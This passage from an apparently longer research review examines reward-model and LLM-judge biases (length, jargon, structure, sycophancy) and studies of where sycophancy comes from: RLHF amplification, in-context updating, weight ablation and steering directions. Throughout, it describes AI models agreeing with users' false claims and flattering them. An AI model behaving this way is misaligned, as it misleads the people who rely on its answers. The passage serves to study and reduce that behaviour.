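skew = pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with more of the feature / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the evaluator disagrees with the human majority / all pairs

The reward models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of pairs. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a reward model's (+0.36).

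The averages combine features with very different results. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to chance, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, but the LLM judges chose it much more often, in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

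The results for length and jargon count against the idea that reward models simply reproduce their raters' preferences, because a model that did so should respond to an isolated feature as people do. The training data may explain the difference. All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from it. When only one response in a pair used jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. In ordinary responses, jargon may accompany expertise or detail, which would lead a reward model to favor it. The rewriting added jargon without those merits, and people rejected it.

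The same data give reason for caution about the worked example, which took its 65.5% from them. Where only one response was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose structure 89.5% of the time, which looks like they turned that preference into a rule. They may instead have recovered a strong human preference that other differences between the responses had obscured, since people also chose structure about nine times in ten once rewriting had removed most of those differences. Jargon doesn't fit the example either. Raters had favoured it 54.4% of the time, so an evaluator that had learned only that preference would always choose jargon, but the real evaluators chose it less than half the time.

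Human judgments are also a weak standard for sycophancy. The published agreement rate implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about 22% of the pairs that had a clear majority. If all three had tossed a coin to choose between the two versions, they would have been unanimous on 25%. The raters therefore had no consistent preference, so the reward models' 40.6% miscalibration on this feature is poor evidence that the models were wrong.

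The LLM judges preferred sycophantic responses even though the flattery was aimed at the user. A typical response opened with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" A wish to be flattered could not explain the judges' preference, even if they had one. They seem to have learned that agreeable responses are good, which preference training might teach. But the preference data behind these commercial models are not public, and the reward models with known data did not share the bias.

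### What retraining shows

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add the feature to the response that raters had rejected. Further training the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature produced the following changes, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
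|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | 4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | 3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and the models' RewardBench scores hardly changed. But the models' choices clearly moved closer to people's only for jargon and vagueness. The reward models had not favored structure or sycophancy more than people did to begin with, so penalizing those features tended to move the models' choices further from people's.

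Retraining shows that preference data can reduce a bias, but not that preference data caused it. The correlations don't establish the cause either. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which may already favour lists or technical language, and the people who judged the rewritten pairs were not those who had labelled the training data.

A better test would train several reward models from the same base model on the same pairs, but alter the recorded choices so that the more structured response wins 65.5%, 50% or 34.5% of the time. If the models' bias toward structure rose and fell with these percentages, the preference data would be its source. If the model trained on the 50% split still scored structured responses higher, the bias would have to come from elsewhere, probably from pretraining. The cross-tuning experiment used similar logic but swapped only instruction data.

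### How preference training can amplify sycophancy

Researchers have long suspected that preference training makes models sycophantic. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for its truthfulness and other qualities. They also found that models trained on people's preferences rewarded sycophantic responses. Preference training became the usual explanation of sycophancy, but these findings did not show how a modest preference among raters could produce a marked change in a model.

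Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model trains to earn high scores from a reward model while staying close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the result is

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × score)

where β is the strength of the push towards high scores. Suppose a user states a false belief and every response either agrees or corrects it. If agreeing responses all score 0.64 higher than corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.64β). The table shows how often the model would then agree.

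| Strength of training (β) | Agreed 30% of the time before | Agreed 1% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 91% | 20% |

Strong training therefore turns a small difference in scores into near-constant agreement where the model was already inclined to agree. There is much less agreement to amplify where the model was confident of the facts. The same amplification happens without further training if a system writes several responses and returns the highest-scoring one, because a larger batch is more likely to include an agreeable response.

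The difference in scores has to come from the raters' choices, but agreeing responses can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose that people choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the error is glaring. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but Bradley-Terry scores follow the log-odds of their choices, which average 0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99), or about −0.09. If the Bradley-Terry model fits these choices, weak training would make the language model slightly less sycophantic. Stronger training depends more on the highest-scoring responses, so a few agreeing responses with exceptional scores could reverse the result.

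Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favor agreeing with a user over correcting a mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score for about 30% to 40% of prompts.

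Picking the best response from a larger batch made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts. A model also agreed with users more often after RLHF than before it. However, the scored responses came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would write without that instruction.

These results support amplification but not the view that preference training always favours agreement, since the reward models scored correction higher than agreement on most prompts. This could help explain why Huang and Cai found that later training made some model families yield more to users and others less.

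Shapira and colleagues also suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeable response may feel more supportive, even to someone who does not share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the user's mistake and so think the agreeing response is correct. In the second case, raters choose what they think is true rather than what flatters them, but the reward model still learns that agreement is good. If shared mistakes contribute to sycophancy, it should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses than when a stranger does. The researchers present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

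### Sycophancy as updating on context

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that the usual explanation overstates the user's role. A useful model has to revise its answers when a document, a tool or a person supplies new information. They propose that factual sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's false claim, is this same updating with too much weight given to a poorly supported claim. (Itai Shapira is the first author of both papers.)

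One study tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer to each, and varied who endorsed it. Endorsements from experts and textbooks changed the models' answers far more often than a user who said "I believe the answer is" and named the same option. Sources with a higher stated accuracy also had more influence. When a user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the one the source endorsed.

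Users may influence a model's answer because they will read it, as well as because they made the claim. People who agree with someone only to please them have less reason to agree if the other person will never know. The researchers therefore told the models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they said that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false claim had about the same effect whether or not the models were told the user would see the answer.

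A null result like this would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions. To check, the researchers asked the models who would receive the response and gave them a side task in which one option earned points only if the user received it. The models correctly identified the recipient, and their choices in the side task depended on whether the user would receive the response.

This is good evidence against a calculated bid for approval, but weaker evidence against preference training as the origin, because training could produce a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the response. Raters judge responses they can see, so a model has little chance to learn that agreement goes unrewarded when nobody sees it. The instruction that only correctness counted may also have discouraged the model from pleasing the user in both conditions.

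Sycophancy and useful updating also rose and fell together. For half the questions in this comparison, the model had first answered wrongly and the added claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks less sycophantic, but it also accepted good corrections much less often. This could just mean that Opus is more confident in its answers. Confidence is a harder way to explain changes within a single model, and prompts that warned a model against deferring to users also made it less responsive to credible sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 for the four models above.

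### Weights that serve both

To find out whether the two behaviours share machinery, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad removed weights from two smaller models, Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce those answers without a given weight w:

predicted rise in loss = −w × (slope of the loss with respect to w)

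Setting 1,000 weights to zero, out of billions, reduced how often Llama gave in to users on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%, and how often Qwen did from 51.3% to 29.4%. These were the weights with the highest-ranking estimates, excluding those that seemed important for ordinary questions and instructions. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location made almost no difference. Removing the selected weights left general ability mostly intact, though Qwen lost 3.6 points on one broad test of knowledge.

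Although none of the 512 cases mentioned an outside source, the models also became less responsive to sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal. Helpful claims gave the right answer to a question the model had first got wrong, and harmful claims did the reverse.

| Model | Who made the claim | Helpful claims | Harmful claims |
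|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | User | 5.91 → 2.95 | 5.59 → 3.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | Reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5 | User | 19.06 → 13.29 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Qwen2.5 | Reliable source | 24.86 → 18.72 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The selected weights overlapped with those selected for sycophancy by 38.8% in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen, while a selection based on recalling facts gave about 1%.

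The overlap is far above the 1% control, but it may partly reflect the question format. Both selections used multiple-choice questions and claims about particular options, while the control used open questions with no claims. Some of the shared weights might help a model pick out an option that the prompt has mentioned. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the attention heads responsible for cue-following in multiple-choice questions played only a modest role elsewhere. A prompt that mentioned an option without endorsing it would make a closer control.

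The result most relevant to judging is that the removal did not reduce feedback sycophancy, in which a model is too positive about a user's work. Llama's average rate of positive feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems went from 49.4% to 49.9%, and Qwen's rose from 42.2% to 47.9%. Measures of excessive validation in personal advice hardly changed either. Updating may therefore explain why a judge adopts a user's wrong answer but not why it is too kind to an essay. A trained preference for agreeable responses seems more plausible for the second behaviour, because being kind to an essay adds no information about the facts.

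### Separate directions

Kumar and Chopra's interventions, by contrast, partly separated deference to users from deference to sources. If sycophancy were only general updating, removing one kind of deference without the other should be difficult.

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) drew finer distinctions between agreeing with a user who was wrong, agreeing with a user who was right, and praising the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and found a direction for each behaviour by much the same method as Kumar and Chopra.

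In early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in the last layers. The direction for praise was different throughout. Adding one direction to the activations made the corresponding behaviour more common and had little effect on the other two.

The two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the answer is true, so a direction that separates them might represent truth as well as deference. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) offers some evidence that truth is not the whole difference. It reports that strengthening a truthfulness direction in Gemma 3 made its answers more accurate but did little to stop users from changing them, while using a separate sycophancy direction made the answers more stable.

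The structure also varies between models. According to *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), deference on facts and deference on opinions have a more unified representation in Gemma 3 (12B) and more distinct ones in Llama 3.1 (8B). *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no direction that could control giving in. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tried steering, Llama's rate of giving in to users fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%. A direction found in one model and task may therefore not be a reliable guide to others.

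Shared weights are still compatible with separate directions. Removing a weight can weaken several behaviours because each weight contributes to many computations, while a direction can carry a single signal. A model could use the same early computations to detect that somebody has endorsed an answer, then use separate signals in later layers to represent who endorsed it and whether the claim is true. The near-identical directions in early layers are consistent with this explanation, as is the strong similarity between Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions. The weights also overlapped only partially, so some may be specific to users.

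That leaves preference training with a smaller but testable role in factual sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that an unsupported claim influenced models more when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another person with no stated expertise. The wording did not suggest that the user was better informed, so general updating does not readily explain the difference. A researcher could measure this difference and the effect of a professor's endorsement at successive checkpoints of one model. If preference training teaches deference to users specifically, the gap between the user's and the friend's influence should widen during that stage, while the professor's influence stays about the same. If the gap and the professor's influence both grew, preference training would be making the model more responsive to context in general.
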